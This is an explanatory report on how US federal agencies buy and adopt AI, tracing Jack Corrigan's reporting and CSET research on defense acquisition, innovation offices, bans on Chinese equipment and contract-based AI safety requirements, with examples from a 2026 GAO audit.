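# Jack Corrigan on how the US government buys and adopts AI

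## How federal agencies buy technology, and what Corrigan has written about it

Jack Corrigan is a researcher and former journalist who has written about how the United States government buys and adopts technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies build most of the leading AI models, so a federal agency that wants AI usually has to buy it. Purchasing rules affect which system the agency gets, how soon and on what terms. Acquisition is the whole process of defining a need, buying something to meet it and supporting it in use, and procurement is the buying part.

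Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to the Federal Chief Information Officer. Much of what follows about the buying process draws on *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal spending for Congress. The auditors interviewed officials at five agencies and studied 13 AI purchases at four of them, reading 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. They chose the purchases for variety, so the cases are examples of what can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

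### Who makes the rules

Congress provides the money and passes the underlying statutes. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) contains the contracting rules that implement those statutes, and agencies add their own supplements. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sends agencies memoranda on how to use and buy AI. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many agencies can buy from. The buying agency still has wide latitude. It chooses how to buy, writes or accepts the contract terms, and oversees the work.

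In April 2025 the President ordered officials to cut the FAR down to provisions that are required by statute or needed to make procurement simple and effective or to protect economic and national security interests. The council in charge of the regulation has issued new text part by part, and agencies are adopting it through their own guidance before the formal rulemaking. The White House has also been moving purchases toward GSA. In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, a program in which it negotiates with technology companies for the whole government. That August it reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

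### One purchase, from need to use

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, wanted generative AI to help write hazard mitigation plans, which set out how a community will limit the damage from future disasters. FEMA's staff would normally have turned this need into requirements next, then researched the market and published a solicitation, which invites companies to make offers.

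Agencies sometimes rush this stage. The Department of Defense (DOD) first paid for Maven, a program that uses computer vision to pick out potential targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Program officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries the work depended on. They are now writing performance measures into the follow-on contracts.

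A careful start takes time, though, and FEMA officials concluded that a new contract for their specific requirements would miss key deadlines. They bought through GSA's Federal Supply Schedule instead, a set of catalogs from which agencies order at prices that GSA has already negotiated with approved vendors. Their worry about delay was reasonable. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told the auditors that a contract under the FAR can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals. In GovCIO Media's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*, an official named Chaudhry similarly complains that market research is out of date within six months, before anyone has written the contract. Chaudhry adds that if a government-wide contract is already in place, the buyer only has to worry about a task order, which is a single order under that contract.

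If FEMA had run its own competition, it would next have evaluated the offers, negotiated and chosen a winner. At this stage, agencies run short of people who understand the product. Officials on a VA project that helps decide veterans' benefits claims struggled to write good criteria for comparing bids because they had too few technical experts.

Pricing is another difficulty. A fixed price works when the agency can describe exactly what it needs. Otherwise, the FAR allows the agency to reimburse the vendor's costs, within limits. AI vendors often charge license fees as well, and these can be large. The Army rejected one proposal for targeting software on its XM-30 combat vehicle that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million annually across the fleet.

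An agency also settles who may use the data and the results when it awards a contract. FEMA, for example, did not obtain certain data rights when it bought a system that estimates storm and flood damage from aerial images, so its staff could not share the system's outputs with other federal agencies or the states.

After an agency awards a contract, a responsible official has to authorize the system before it goes into service, and the agency then monitors how it performs. Monitoring matters more for AI than for most software because a model can become less reliable over time (model drift). This is one reason agencies in GAO's sample mostly bought AI as a continuing service rather than a finished product. GSA regularly tests the models it offers other agencies through USAi, its shared chatbot platform, partly to judge whether a new version justifies a higher price.

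FEMA had less control over its planning tool. The existing contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add, and the agency could not require the vendor to run tests after award to improve the planning features. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026, though the audit does not link the retirement to these limits. The case still shows the tradeoff in using a ready-made contract, since FEMA got its service sooner but gave up some control over it after award.

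### Agreements outside the FAR

Congress has also allowed certain agencies to buy through other transaction agreements, which are generally not subject to the FAR. DOD can use them for research, for prototypes and, under some conditions, for production afterward. A company that has never sold to the government may be put off by federal terms on intellectual property, the long wait for an award or the need to set up an accounting system that only the government requires. Other transaction agreements let the two sides negotiate these points more as two businesses would. In July 2025, DOD signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million.

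Agencies also use less common instruments, such as partnership intermediary agreements, under which an outside body helps move technology into government. The Air Force used one with the Wright Brothers Institute to support work on a chatbot similar to ChatGPT.

In earlier work, GAO found that other transaction agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than contracts under the FAR. OMB has advised agencies that they may need more transparency when an AI system supports a use that it classes as high-impact. An agency that uses one of these agreements to buy AI for a high-impact use therefore has to negotiate for the transparency it needs.

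### How a requirement reaches a vendor

The government can use a law, a government-wide memorandum or a contract clause to require AI vendors to disclose information or to keep certain components out of their products. The choice affects how binding the requirement is.

A law is the hardest to undo because only Congress can repeal it. The compiled text of the SECURE Technology Act (U.S. Congress, 2019) has a title on supply chain security in federal acquisition, including a section on agencies' powers to reduce supply chain risks when they buy "covered articles".

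OMB memoranda can be issued quickly, but they can also be rescinded quickly. On September 24, 2024, OMB's director at the time issued purchasing guidance in memorandum M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024). By April 2025, a new administration had rescinded it and OMB had issued a replacement, M-25-22.

A memorandum is also addressed to agencies, not companies, so it affects a vendor only if agencies act on it, usually by changing their policies, and they do not always do so. M-25-22 calls on agencies to share what they learn from buying AI, including useful contract language, in an online repository that GSA was to build. Officials at DOD, Homeland Security, VA and GSA told GAO that they were not prepared to do this because their policies did not require anyone to collect the lessons. All four agencies have since agreed to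 change those policies.

A contract clause binds the vendor directly. It may be standard language from the FAR or an agency supplement, or the agency may draft it for one purchase. A clause covers only the contracts that contain it. FEMA, for example, wanted tests that its contract did not provide for. VA officials said that their department's standard AI language was out of date and that they were drafting stronger security terms themselves, but would have liked government-wide wording to borrow. GSA is well placed to supply such wording because many agencies order through it. In May, Kelley (2026) reported in the trade publication Nextgov that GSA was preparing changes to its AI provisions that would favor firm fixed prices.

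### Corrigan's reporting

Corrigan first took up these questions as a reporter. After earning degrees in journalism and economics at Northwestern University, he wrote for publications around his hometown, Chicago, and joined Nextgov in 2017, according to Defense One's *Author Archive*. Defense One and Government Executive also ran his stories. Several of his stories covered purchases that had little to do with AI. One, listed in Government Executive's *Author Archive*, was about GSA's award of a $700 billion charge card program to Citibank and U.S. Bank. Another, listed in Nextgov's *Author Archive*, was about the contracts that DOD's information technology agency planned for 2020, 12 of which were worth more than $100 million each.

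Three of Corrigan's news reports from the autumn of 2019 are closely related to this subject. The plans and opinions in them come from the officials and documents he covered and are not evidence of his own views.

In September he reported on a software search by the Defense Innovation Unit, which DOD set up in 2015 to build ties with startups. According to Defense One's *Pentagon Wants AI to Interpret ‘Strategic Activity’ Around the Globe* (2019), the unit wanted commercial software that could read news, social media, patents and academic journals in several languages, report its findings and let officials trace each conclusion to its source. Companies had only to fill in an online form and attach five pages or 15 slides. The unit planned to award a prototype contract within 60 days of the October 5 deadline and hoped to have a working system within 12 months, with a production contract possible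 after that. It was using a Commercial Solutions Opening, an alternative procedure for attracting companies that had not sold to the government before.

Two months later he covered a slower purchase. DOD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, created in 2018 as a hub for the department's AI work, needed companies to help set up the cloud platform where it would build and test its tools. According to *The Pentagon's AI Center Needs a Cloud Integrator* (Nextgov, 2019), the center planned to collect replies from interested firms by December 6, meet with industry in early January, ask for formal proposals in the second quarter of 2020 and choose a winner by September 30, about ten months after the first notice.

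The platform was also to rely heavily on a second purchase, a $10 billion department-wide cloud contract that Microsoft had won in October after months of lawsuits. New bid protests, the formal challenges that losing companies can bring, threatened more delay. Comparing the two timetables would not be a fair test of the procedures, because both were plans and a prototype of one analytical tool is a much smaller purchase than the engineering of a secure platform for a whole department. Still, the alternative procedure let a company bid with a few slides, and the first award came before any commitment to production.

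The third story, Nextgov's *Supply Chain Security Requires Acquisition Reform, Security Experts Say* (2019), covered a November conference where officials argued that warnings about foreign vendors would do little good unless agencies also changed how they buy. Michele Iversen, a risk official at DOD, said that the department vetted vendors well for weapons and other critical projects but did not always do so for routine purchases. It was easier to avoid well-known companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky Lab than to vet the hundreds of thousands of firms that sell to the government, each with its own suppliers. Iversen urged buyers to look into those suppliers and to ask for a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program. John Boyens of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and guidance, added that companies would not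 invest in better security tools until agencies started asking for them.

### Research at CSET

After Nextgov, Corrigan collaborated on a book about recent trends in the US political economy, then joined Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. He rose to senior research analyst and is now a non-resident fellow. His interests shifted while he was there. When he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in February 2024, his official biography listed his subjects as the innovation ecosystem, competition with China and the US technology workforce. CSET's later profile of him lists competition policy first.

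Three of his research publications deal directly with government buying. "Ending Innovation Tourism" (2021), which he wrote with Melissa Flagg, is about why DOD struggles to adopt commercial technology. In 2022, he wrote a report with Michael Kratsios and Sergio Fontanez on the federal powers to keep risky foreign technology out of American networks. Corrigan and Kratsios also made its argument for general readers in *Foreign Policy*. By August 2023, he had contributed to a data brief that used procurement records from April to November 2020 to compare what DOD and the Chinese military were buying. His 2024 testimony, on the security threats from Chinese information and communications technology, addressed a subject related to the 2022 report.

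The rest of Corrigan's writing relates to government buying only indirectly. It includes a paper on whether the defense community can attract technical talent. In August 2024, he and Owen J. Daniels also wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations about how agencies might govern AI after a Supreme Court ruling on their powers.

The largest group is about market power, which affects purchasing because a government can only choose among existing suppliers. It includes an article in *TIME* on Google's antitrust defeat (August 2024), a three-part CSET series on the investments of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft (October and November 2024) and a 2025 report on keeping the AI market competitive. "America goes all-in on Big AI", which Corrigan wrote alone for DefenseScoop in December 2024, is the most closely related to government demand because it is about a presidential memorandum that favored large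 models from major technology firms. In January 2025, he and Sam Bresnick discussed the Chinese company DeepSeek in *Newsweek*. That April, he published two pieces in *The National Interest*, one with Bresnick on rebuilding the physical economy and one with Vikram Venkatram on march-in rights, the government's power to let others license patents from research it funded.

As of July 2026, CSET's list of Corrigan's work included no report devoted to AI contract terms or to OMB's guidance on AI. His published arguments are relevant to both, but applying them to either is an inference.

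## From 2021: barriers to military adoption and the people who do the buying

*Ending Innovation Tourism* (Flagg and Corrigan, 2021), Corrigan's earliest research publication on government buying, deals with a problem DOD had worked on for years. Startups were building technology the military wanted, but little of it was reaching ships, aircraft or vehicles. Flagg and Corrigan blamed the department's leaders, who had set up offices to find commercial technology but had not connected them to the people who buy weapons.

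The problem stems from a change in who pays for research. In 1960, about a third of the world's research funding went to US national defense. By 2018, the federal government paid for only 22 percent of American research and development, and less than half of that was for defense. Companies had taken the lead, and most had little reason to sell to the military. Battlefield equipment has to meet much higher standards than consumer products, and DOD can take years to settle its requirements, sign a contract and evaluate what it receives. Startups, unlike established contractors, may run out of cash while they wait.

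DOD responded by creating innovation offices. The best known is the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), whose software search Corrigan had covered as a reporter. By March 2021, the research organization MITRE had listed 28 such offices. A typical office looks for promising commercial products, pays for a prototype, tests it and offers the company a faster route to a contract with a military customer. At DIU, the process usually takes one to two years.

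### Why the offices had little effect

Flagg and Corrigan first argue that DOD manages and funds the innovation offices as research. Programs of record, the large acquisition programs for which Congress appropriates specific funds, have separate budgets and a separate chain of command. An innovation office can therefore pay for a prototype but can't commit to the large orders that would make the military a worthwhile customer. Flagg and Corrigan compare the offices to tourists who visit a shop, spend a little and move on.

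The way DOD buys equipment explains why even a successful prototype tends to end up as an add-on. The department awards contracts for platforms, such as a destroyer, and for systems, such as the destroyer's radar. It generally leaves the prime contractor to find and integrate the components. Program managers care most about delivering on time, on budget and to specification, so they favor prime contractors they know, who in turn favor subcontractors they know. Small technology companies usually make components, and they need to join this chain while engineers are still designing the platform. The innovation offices instead work with whichever military customers volunteer, and many of the resulting products are additions to existing equipment. Late additions can make a system harder to maintain, introduce security flaws and interfere with other parts. Flagg and Corrigan accept that the approach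 works for cheap, replaceable products that have little to do with other equipment, such as DIU's small commercial drones and wearable devices that detect illness.

DIU was also tiny. In fiscal year 2021, it received $66.9 million, less than 0.03 percent of the roughly $248 billion DOD had for acquisition ($137 billion for procurement and $111 billion for research, development and testing). Established contractors dominated spending. Of the $1.86 trillion DOD paid its vendors over fiscal years 2016 to 2020, $947 billion went to just 25 of them, including $630 billion to the top five.

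These figures show how little DIU could buy by itself, but there is less evidence on how often its prototypes led to large orders from other buyers. The offices disclosed few details about their products or customers. From public information, including DIU's annual report for 2020, Flagg and Corrigan inferred that only a limited number of technologies had moved to large-scale procurement and that fewer still had reached the field. They did not think a bigger budget would solve the problem while the offices remained cut off from procurement.

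### The proposals and the reaction in 2021

The authors did not expect an overhaul of defense acquisition within the next decade, so they proposed changes DOD could make with its existing powers. Its leaders would set two goals, spreading knowledge of commercial technology among buyers and getting that technology into programs of record. They would also tell each office what it had to contribute. Companies would get a single point of entry.

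Flagg and Corrigan proposed that innovation offices record what they learned about companies and products in a shared database. Program managers would have to use that information when they wrote solicitations and contract specifications, or justify in writing why they had not. In an interview for Nextgov's *DOD Wants Emerging Tech But Acts Like an Innovation Tourist, Report Says* (2021), Corrigan called this requirement the recommendation "most critical to solving this problem". Federal rules already required market research before certain purchases, but nobody had to consult the innovation offices. DOD was running about a thousand programs of record at a time, far too many for DIU's staff to advise one by one. Flagg and Corrigan also wanted cooperation to count in evaluations and promotions for both program managers and innovation office staff.

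Finally, they asked DOD to bring startups and prime contractors together through consortia, jointly funded prize contests or training programs run by the contractors. Many startups feared that a large contractor would take their intellectual property, and the contractors found that newcomers often had unrealistic ideas about specifications, profits and schedules.

Most of the press coverage repeated the argument without testing it. Breaking Defense's *To Transform Tech, DoD Must Stop Being An ‘Innovation Tourist’* (2021) added that some members of Congress, including Jim Langevin, already recognized many of the same problems. Langevin's House subcommittee was working that week on programs to bring private technology into DOD.

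A more searching response came from Acquisition Talk, a blog on defense purchasing. *The Pentagon’s “innovation tourism” problem isn’t what you might think* (2021) agreed with the description of the problem but not the remedies, which seemed to amount to telling officials to try harder at jobs they already had. It questioned what a manager could do with excellent market information without a funded requirement to act on it. The post blamed the Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution process, which DOD uses to allocate money. It argued that officials were already doing about as well as that process allowed, but lacked money they could move around within a portfolio of programs.

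Flagg and Corrigan had themselves described the budget process as poorly suited to commercial innovation, so the disagreement is about whether better information helps before the budget rules change. That probably depends on the stage of the program. A manager who is still drafting a solicitation can ask for a better product without new money, but can do much less with the same information once the requirements and budget are fixed.

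### Counting contracts and counting dollars

Corrigan's next study of military purchasing, the data brief *U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases* (2023), seems at first to contradict the figures on concentration. He and six co-authors, including Konaev and Fedasiuk, compared eight months of American and Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. They looked for purchases of equipment, services and research in seven areas, such as autonomous vehicles, surveillance, logistics and target recognition, and found that the two militaries were giving similar attention to similar uses of AI.

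According to CSET's summary of the brief, the 300 American contracts were spread over 249 vendors, only 36 of which had more than one. The 119 Chinese contracts were similarly spread over 102 vendors, but universities won 14 percent of the Chinese contracts, compared with 3 percent of the American ones.

Both findings can be true because the brief counted contracts, while the earlier figures measured DOD's spending on everything it buys. For example, Inside Defense reported that DOD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had given the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year contract from that period worth up to $800 million. In a count of contracts, that award and a small one for a prototype each count as one.

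More recent records show both patterns. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. About three-quarters of the contracts were from DOD. A few large firms held much of the value, yet 87 percent of the vendors had only one or two contracts. Together, the contracts could be worth up to $91.8 billion, but agencies had committed only $7.2 billion and may never spend the full amount.

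The spread of vendors in 2020 is also weak evidence that DOD had succeeded with startups. Most of the vendors with a single contract were small, specialized defense companies. Flagg and Corrigan's argument depends on whether a first contract leads to a second, and an eight-month window is too short to show that. The data brief lists other limitations: the seven areas were far from exhaustive, many records did not fit neatly into any of them, and the pandemic had disrupted supply chains. It also includes a warning that the findings might not apply to military AI purchasing more broadly.

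### Technical workers in defense

Getting commercial technology into a weapon also takes people who understand the technology. In August 2023, Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan, in *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent*, compared how well DOD, its contractors and other industries were attracting such people. They defined technical talent as workers in 18 occupations, mostly in computing and mathematics, such as software developers, data scientists and network administrators. The study does not cover contracting officers, who negotiate and sign agreements for the government.

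The authors used LinkedIn profiles processed by the data firm Revelio Labs, which sorts jobs into 1,000 roles. They picked out 111 technical roles and found about 12.6 million US positions that started between 1998 and 2021. They followed people from job to job.

DOD's share of new technical positions fell from 3 percent in 2002–2005 to 0.9 percent in 2018–2021, while the share at six large technology companies (Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Netflix, Google and Microsoft) rose from 1.9 to 8.2 percent. DOD's share fell partly because of growth elsewhere, but its number of new positions also dropped, from about 51,000 in 2010–2013 to 29,000 in 2018–2021. More than 75 percent of the moves between DOD and other sectors were departures from DOD. The data contain 167 moves from the six companies to DOD and 1,525 in the other direction.

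About a quarter of the technical workers who left DOD for another sector went to defense contractors, where they may well have kept working on military projects, so the loss may be smaller than it looks. The authors suggest that DOD use those contractors to reach technical talent. They found that people stayed longer in defense jobs than in jobs in other sectors, which preserves experience but brings in fewer new ideas. About 20 percent of DOD's technical workers had degrees from highly ranked computer science programs, compared with more than 60 percent at the six companies, though the authors call this an imperfect measure of quality.

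LinkedIn users write their own profiles, and Revelio's algorithm sometimes assigned jobs to ambiguous roles. The authors' checks suggested only limited bias by place and industry. The study describes movements between jobs but doesn't establish their causes, so it can't show that a shortage of technical workers slowed any particular purchase. Its recommendations include exchanges with software companies, more training for existing staff and moving more DOD data out of classified systems so that people without security clearances can help.

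### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the overhaul that Flagg and Corrigan did not expect. He told DOD to reorganize its program executive offices, which supervised groups of programs, under portfolio acquisition executives. Lopez (2026) explains in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* that program managers answer directly to these executives. According to the law firm Wiley's newsletter *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*, contracting officers do too, and the executives can make tradeoffs across the programs in their portfolios. This is closer to what Acquisition Talk had wanted than to the proposals of 2021. But an order from the secretary can't by itself free up money that Congress has appropriated for one program.

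The order also addresses incentives by requiring scorecards within 180 days to track how long the department takes to turn an approved need into equipment in use, according to Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth: Pentagon ‘Fundamentally Reshaping’ Weapons Buying Process* (2025) reports that the scorecards will also measure how much commercial capability a program contains, although DOD had not fully worked out the metrics when it announced the change. Flagg and Corrigan had also wanted to hold program managers responsible for adopting new technology. But a manager could score well by buying familiar commercial products without ever speaking to DIU, whereas the use-or-explain rule would have required managers to give a reason for ignoring what DIU knew. The department has until November 2027 to move all its major acquisition activities to the new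 model, so it is too early to judge the results.

DIU's own position has changed repeatedly. In January 2025, the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, said DIU needed a bigger budget and more infrastructure to help nontraditional vendors grow (Albon, *Trump's Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*, 2025). DIU's director, Doug Beck, resigned that August (Albon, *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns*, 2025).

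In January 2026, a memorandum from the Department of War (the name many official documents have used for DOD since 2025), *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), made DIU a field activity, a status meant to give it a clear mission and lasting authority. It also put the main innovation offices under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael (2026) told a House subcommittee that May that this was a move from a fragmented system to a unified one. The change addresses Flagg and Corrigan's complaint that the offices were scattered and struggled to work together. It does not address their complaint about the research chain of command, because it placed DIU under the department's research chief, and they had argued in 2021 that "a research office cannot perform a procurement job."

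That arrangement may already have changed. In October 2026, Travis Metz took over DIU from Owen West, who had led it since January. According to a source cited in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* (Vincent, 2026), Metz would report directly to Hegseth. Access to the secretary could help DIU get program managers' attention, but it doesn't give the unit procurement money.

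DIU has also cut its technology priorities from seven, one of which was AI, to three (Bennet 2026, *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment*). In September it announced plans for a contract model that would speed up security clearances for startups (Vincent 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). Gehlhaus and colleagues had named slow clearances as a barrier to hiring technical workers, and startups without cleared staff face a similar barrier when selling to the military.

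### What buyers of AI reported in 2026

GAO's April 2026 audit can be used to test the 2021 diagnosis against actual AI purchases. The auditors took the difficulties that officials at most of the five agencies had raised, grouped them into six areas and checked that all five agencies faced them. The military evidence comes from the Air Force chatbot, the XM-30 targeting software, Maven, and Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure.

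| Challenge area | Example from DOD | Treatment in *Ending Innovation Tourism* |
|---|---|---|
| Access to technical experts | Maven officials formed teams of computer scientists, engineers, testers and security experts | Little; the 2023 talent study takes it up |
| Data and intellectual property rights | Maven staff held a two-day meeting on rights and still wanted training on contract clauses | Only startups' fear of losing ideas to prime contractors |
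| Time frames and contract approaches | Linchpin officials said that five years of development followed by maintenance does not suit AI | Central |
| Requirements and contract terms | Maven's loosely defined early contracts | Central, but mainly about outdated specifications |
| Testing before and after award | Maven officials gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before larger purchases | Mainly the testing of prototypes |
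| Pricing and total cost | Linchpin officials said that buyers often overlook the infrastructure that AI needs after training | None |

The slow process and the trouble with requirements fit the 2021 account well, but pricing does not. On the XM-30, the Army was doing roughly what Flagg and Corrigan recommend by considering AI for a vehicle it was still acquiring. It knew about the product and had an offer, but turned it down because of the license fees. Better market information might have turned up a cheaper vendor, but the obstacle was price, not a lack of contact between the Army and the technology industry.

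Maven also shows that small contracts are not always a sign of tourism. Such contracts let officials compare vendors before committing to a larger purchase, and Maven had a continuing need and follow-on contracts to award. Flagg and Corrigan's criticism applies when an office tests a product that no buyer is ready to order in quantity.

The audit gives more support to their view that DOD spreads knowledge poorly. Officials at every agency said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. At VA, for example, staff retired a suicide prevention tool in January 2023 because it didn't improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost, but they recorded no lessons for the department's other suicide prevention projects. The missing knowledge is about contracts, tests and costs, so a database of companies and products would supply only part of it.

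Written guidance does not fill the gap either. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, took an invented AI program through the planning steps of DOD's main process for buying software and compared it with an ordinary software program. The rules covered frequent updates and general cybersecurity well but had little or nothing on managing training data, tracing versions of a model or deciding when to retrain it. Some of that advice exists in supplementary documents, which each program office has to interpret for itself. The exercise tests the written guidance but can't show how real offices cope, because the program was invented.

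Contracting staff have to turn this guidance into enforceable terms, and there may be fewer of them. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on DOD's January 2026 AI strategy, argues that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are depleting the acquisition workforce just as the strategy gives officials more freedom to waive testing and other controls. The commentary mentions the cuts only as background to a legal argument, so it is better evidence that the workforce is shrinking than of how much. The November 2025 reforms partly counter this by setting four-year minimum terms for program managers, which would give them more time to learn from their own purchases.

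Civilian agencies have lost buyers too. Geoffrey Sage, an official in NASA's procurement office, told a forum covered by GovCIO Media that recent staff cuts had made AI's help more important. The office has started using AI for market research and developing requirements, to get engineers writing good requirements sooner.

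## From 2022: security and safety requirements in purchasing rules

While DOD was trying to buy more commercial technology, other parts of the government were trying to block some of it. In *Banned in D.C.* (2022) and his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024), Corrigan examined the rules against buying communications equipment from foreign companies that might help their governments spy on American networks. Kratsios, one of his two co-authors on the 2022 report, had been chief technology officer in the first Trump administration.

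### Section 889 and the limits of a ban

The best-known of these rules is Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019. It names five Chinese companies: the telecommunications equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, the surveillance camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and the two-way radio maker Hytera. As Corrigan summarizes the law, federal agencies may not use covered equipment from these companies, fund its purchase through grants or loans, or work with contractors that use it anywhere in their networks.

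The rule on contractors is the broadest. A company that sells office furniture to the government cannot use Hikvision cameras in its own warehouse, even if no federal employee ever goes there. Tens of thousands of companies do business with federal agencies, and Corrigan doubted that the agencies could enforce the law against all of them.

Section 889 does not stop a city or school district from spending its own money on the same equipment. Using purchasing records from the data company GovSpend, Corrigan and his co-authors found that at least 1,681 state and local bodies bought products or services from the five companies between 2015 and 2021. The buyers included schools, hospitals, prisons and transit systems. Purchases fell after the federal bans took effect but did not stop. StateScoop reported total spending of about $45 million, or roughly $27,000 per buyer.

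Corrigan told Nextgov that 1,681 was probably "a lowball estimate" because the records did not list purchases in a standard way. Nearly all the purchases were legal. Only five states (Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, Texas and Vermont) had tried to restrict such equipment, and some of their rules covered particular vendors rather than the technology, so other sellers could still supply it. The figures show how widely the equipment had spread, but not whether anyone had used it to spy on the buyers.

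Much of the demand comes from low prices. Corrigan gives the example of a rural school district that can afford a Hikvision or Dahua camera for its playground but not a more expensive one. Even buyers who want to comply may not recognize the equipment, because manufacturers sell it under other brands or as part of someone else's product. A few federal agencies reportedly bought covered equipment this way despite the ban.

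Corrigan also argued that the danger depends on where a device is. A compromised device on a military base is a much bigger problem than the same device in an elementary school. Avoiding Chinese suppliers also doesn't keep Chinese hackers out. In 2023, they exploited a flaw in Microsoft Outlook to read email at the State and Commerce departments.

The 2022 report recommended that the federal government take the lead. According to CSET's summary, it recommended that Congress fund the Commerce Department's work on foreign technology and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stop authorizing equipment from companies on its list of security risks. In November 2022, the FCC stopped authorizing equipment from the five companies in Section 889, although products it had already authorized stayed on the market. The report also recommended more money to replace equipment already in use.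 By the time of the testimony, the FCC's replacement program was about $3.1 billion short.

In 2024, Corrigan recommended relying mainly on two powers that are easier to adjust than a list of companies in a statute. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which the SECURE Technology Act created, can order agencies to stop buying a product or to remove it. The Commerce Department can block transactions by anyone in the United States, including local governments and private companies. Neither body had issued an order when Corrigan testified. Both procedures let a company contest a decision. Corrigan thought this safeguard important after Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, fought its ban in court. Corrigan also wanted officials to concentrate on high-risk uses and to collect data on whether the bans worked.

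The government has since used its powers more. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) lists a wider ban on Kaspersky and measures against certain Chinese connected vehicles. It agrees with Corrigan that banning every risky Chinese product would be expensive and impractical, but considers many of the proposed alternatives inadequate. This is a problem for Corrigan's targeted approach, which leaves some risky equipment in place and so needs another way to make it safe.

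Corrigan also proposed a searchable master list of all federal restrictions. There is a good case for one. Lowe's *The “China Threat” Lists Hadn’t Been Talking* describes separate government lists for exports, imports, investment and immigration that officials had not coordinated well. A master list would help buyers find the rules, though it wouldn't make the rules consistent.

### Can purchasing rules make AI safer?

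A ban depends on who made a product, which can be hard to discover but doesn't change once the buyer knows it. An AI system's safety and reliability depend on the task, the data and the settings, and may change when the vendor updates the model. The buyer therefore needs test results and information from the vendor before awarding the contract, and needs to monitor the system afterward.

Two points from Corrigan's work on foreign equipment seem to apply to this problem, though the work does not cover it. The requirements should depend on the use, because the same chatbot is a small risk when it drafts a newsletter and a larger one when it helps decide who receives benefits. They should also be easy to revise.

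Another limit of purchasing rules is that they bind only the government's own buyers and suppliers, as the figures on local governments illustrate. A contract term can be more detailed than a regulation, but a company can avoid it by not selling to the government. A regulator with the necessary power can set rules for a whole industry, including companies that have never sought a federal contract. CSET lists a 2024 report, which Corrigan co-wrote, on whether agencies can govern AI with their existing powers or need new ones.

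The closest precedent is in cybersecurity. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) looked at how the government had used contracts to make suppliers protect its information. Schoemaker, an Air Force major who was then a fellow at CSET, thought the approach had succeeded in making the federal cybersecurity framework a standard for companies and governments around the world. Getting individual suppliers to comply was much harder.

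DOD at first let suppliers certify their own security. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were not meeting many security requirements, including some of the most basic. DOD then created three levels of assessment. A self-assessment gave low confidence in a supplier's security, a review of its security plans and an interview gave medium confidence, and an on-site inspection gave high confidence. Self-assessments remained unreliable. In a 2022 survey of 300 defense suppliers, 70 percent claimed to comply based on self-assessments, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements.

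Outside inspection also has drawbacks. DOD's proposed Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification would have required most suppliers to pass an audit before they could win a contract. After suppliers and agencies objected, a revised plan cut the number needing audits from 221,286 to 78,085. An audit and certification would cost a company about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. Across some 80,000 companies, the difference is about $1.8 billion a year. Frank Kendall, who later became Air Force secretary, also objected that private auditors would decide who could bid, which he considered the government's job.

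Outside audits worked better for cloud services. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, an auditor examines one product and reports to the government, which decides whether to authorize it. Schoemaker thought this could suit AI because vendors usually sell it as a single product too. He recommended sorting AI systems by risk, auditing only the riskier ones and using contracts to make vendors report incidents.

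The comparison is weaker on what an auditor would check. Cloud auditors work from an established set of security controls. The government's main framework for AI risk was voluntary, and Schoemaker acknowledged that it would need mandatory requirements and a method of assessment before agencies could enforce it.

### Orders and memoranda from 2020 to 2025

Federal rules on AI began as principles for agencies and only gradually became duties for vendors.

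| Rule | What the vendor must do | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960 (December 2020) | Nothing directly | The agency, which also keeps an inventory of its AI | The agency corrects or retires the system |
| OMB memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 (2024) | Meet contract terms that support the agency's testing and monitoring | The agency | The agency stops using the system unless it grants a waiver |
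| OMB memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 (April 2025) | Meet similar terms for high-impact uses and protect government data | The agency | The agency stops the high-impact use unless it grants a waiver |
| "Unbiased AI" order (July 2025) and OMB guidance (December 2025) | Supply a model that follows two principles, with documents about it | The agency, largely from the vendor's documents | The agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning |
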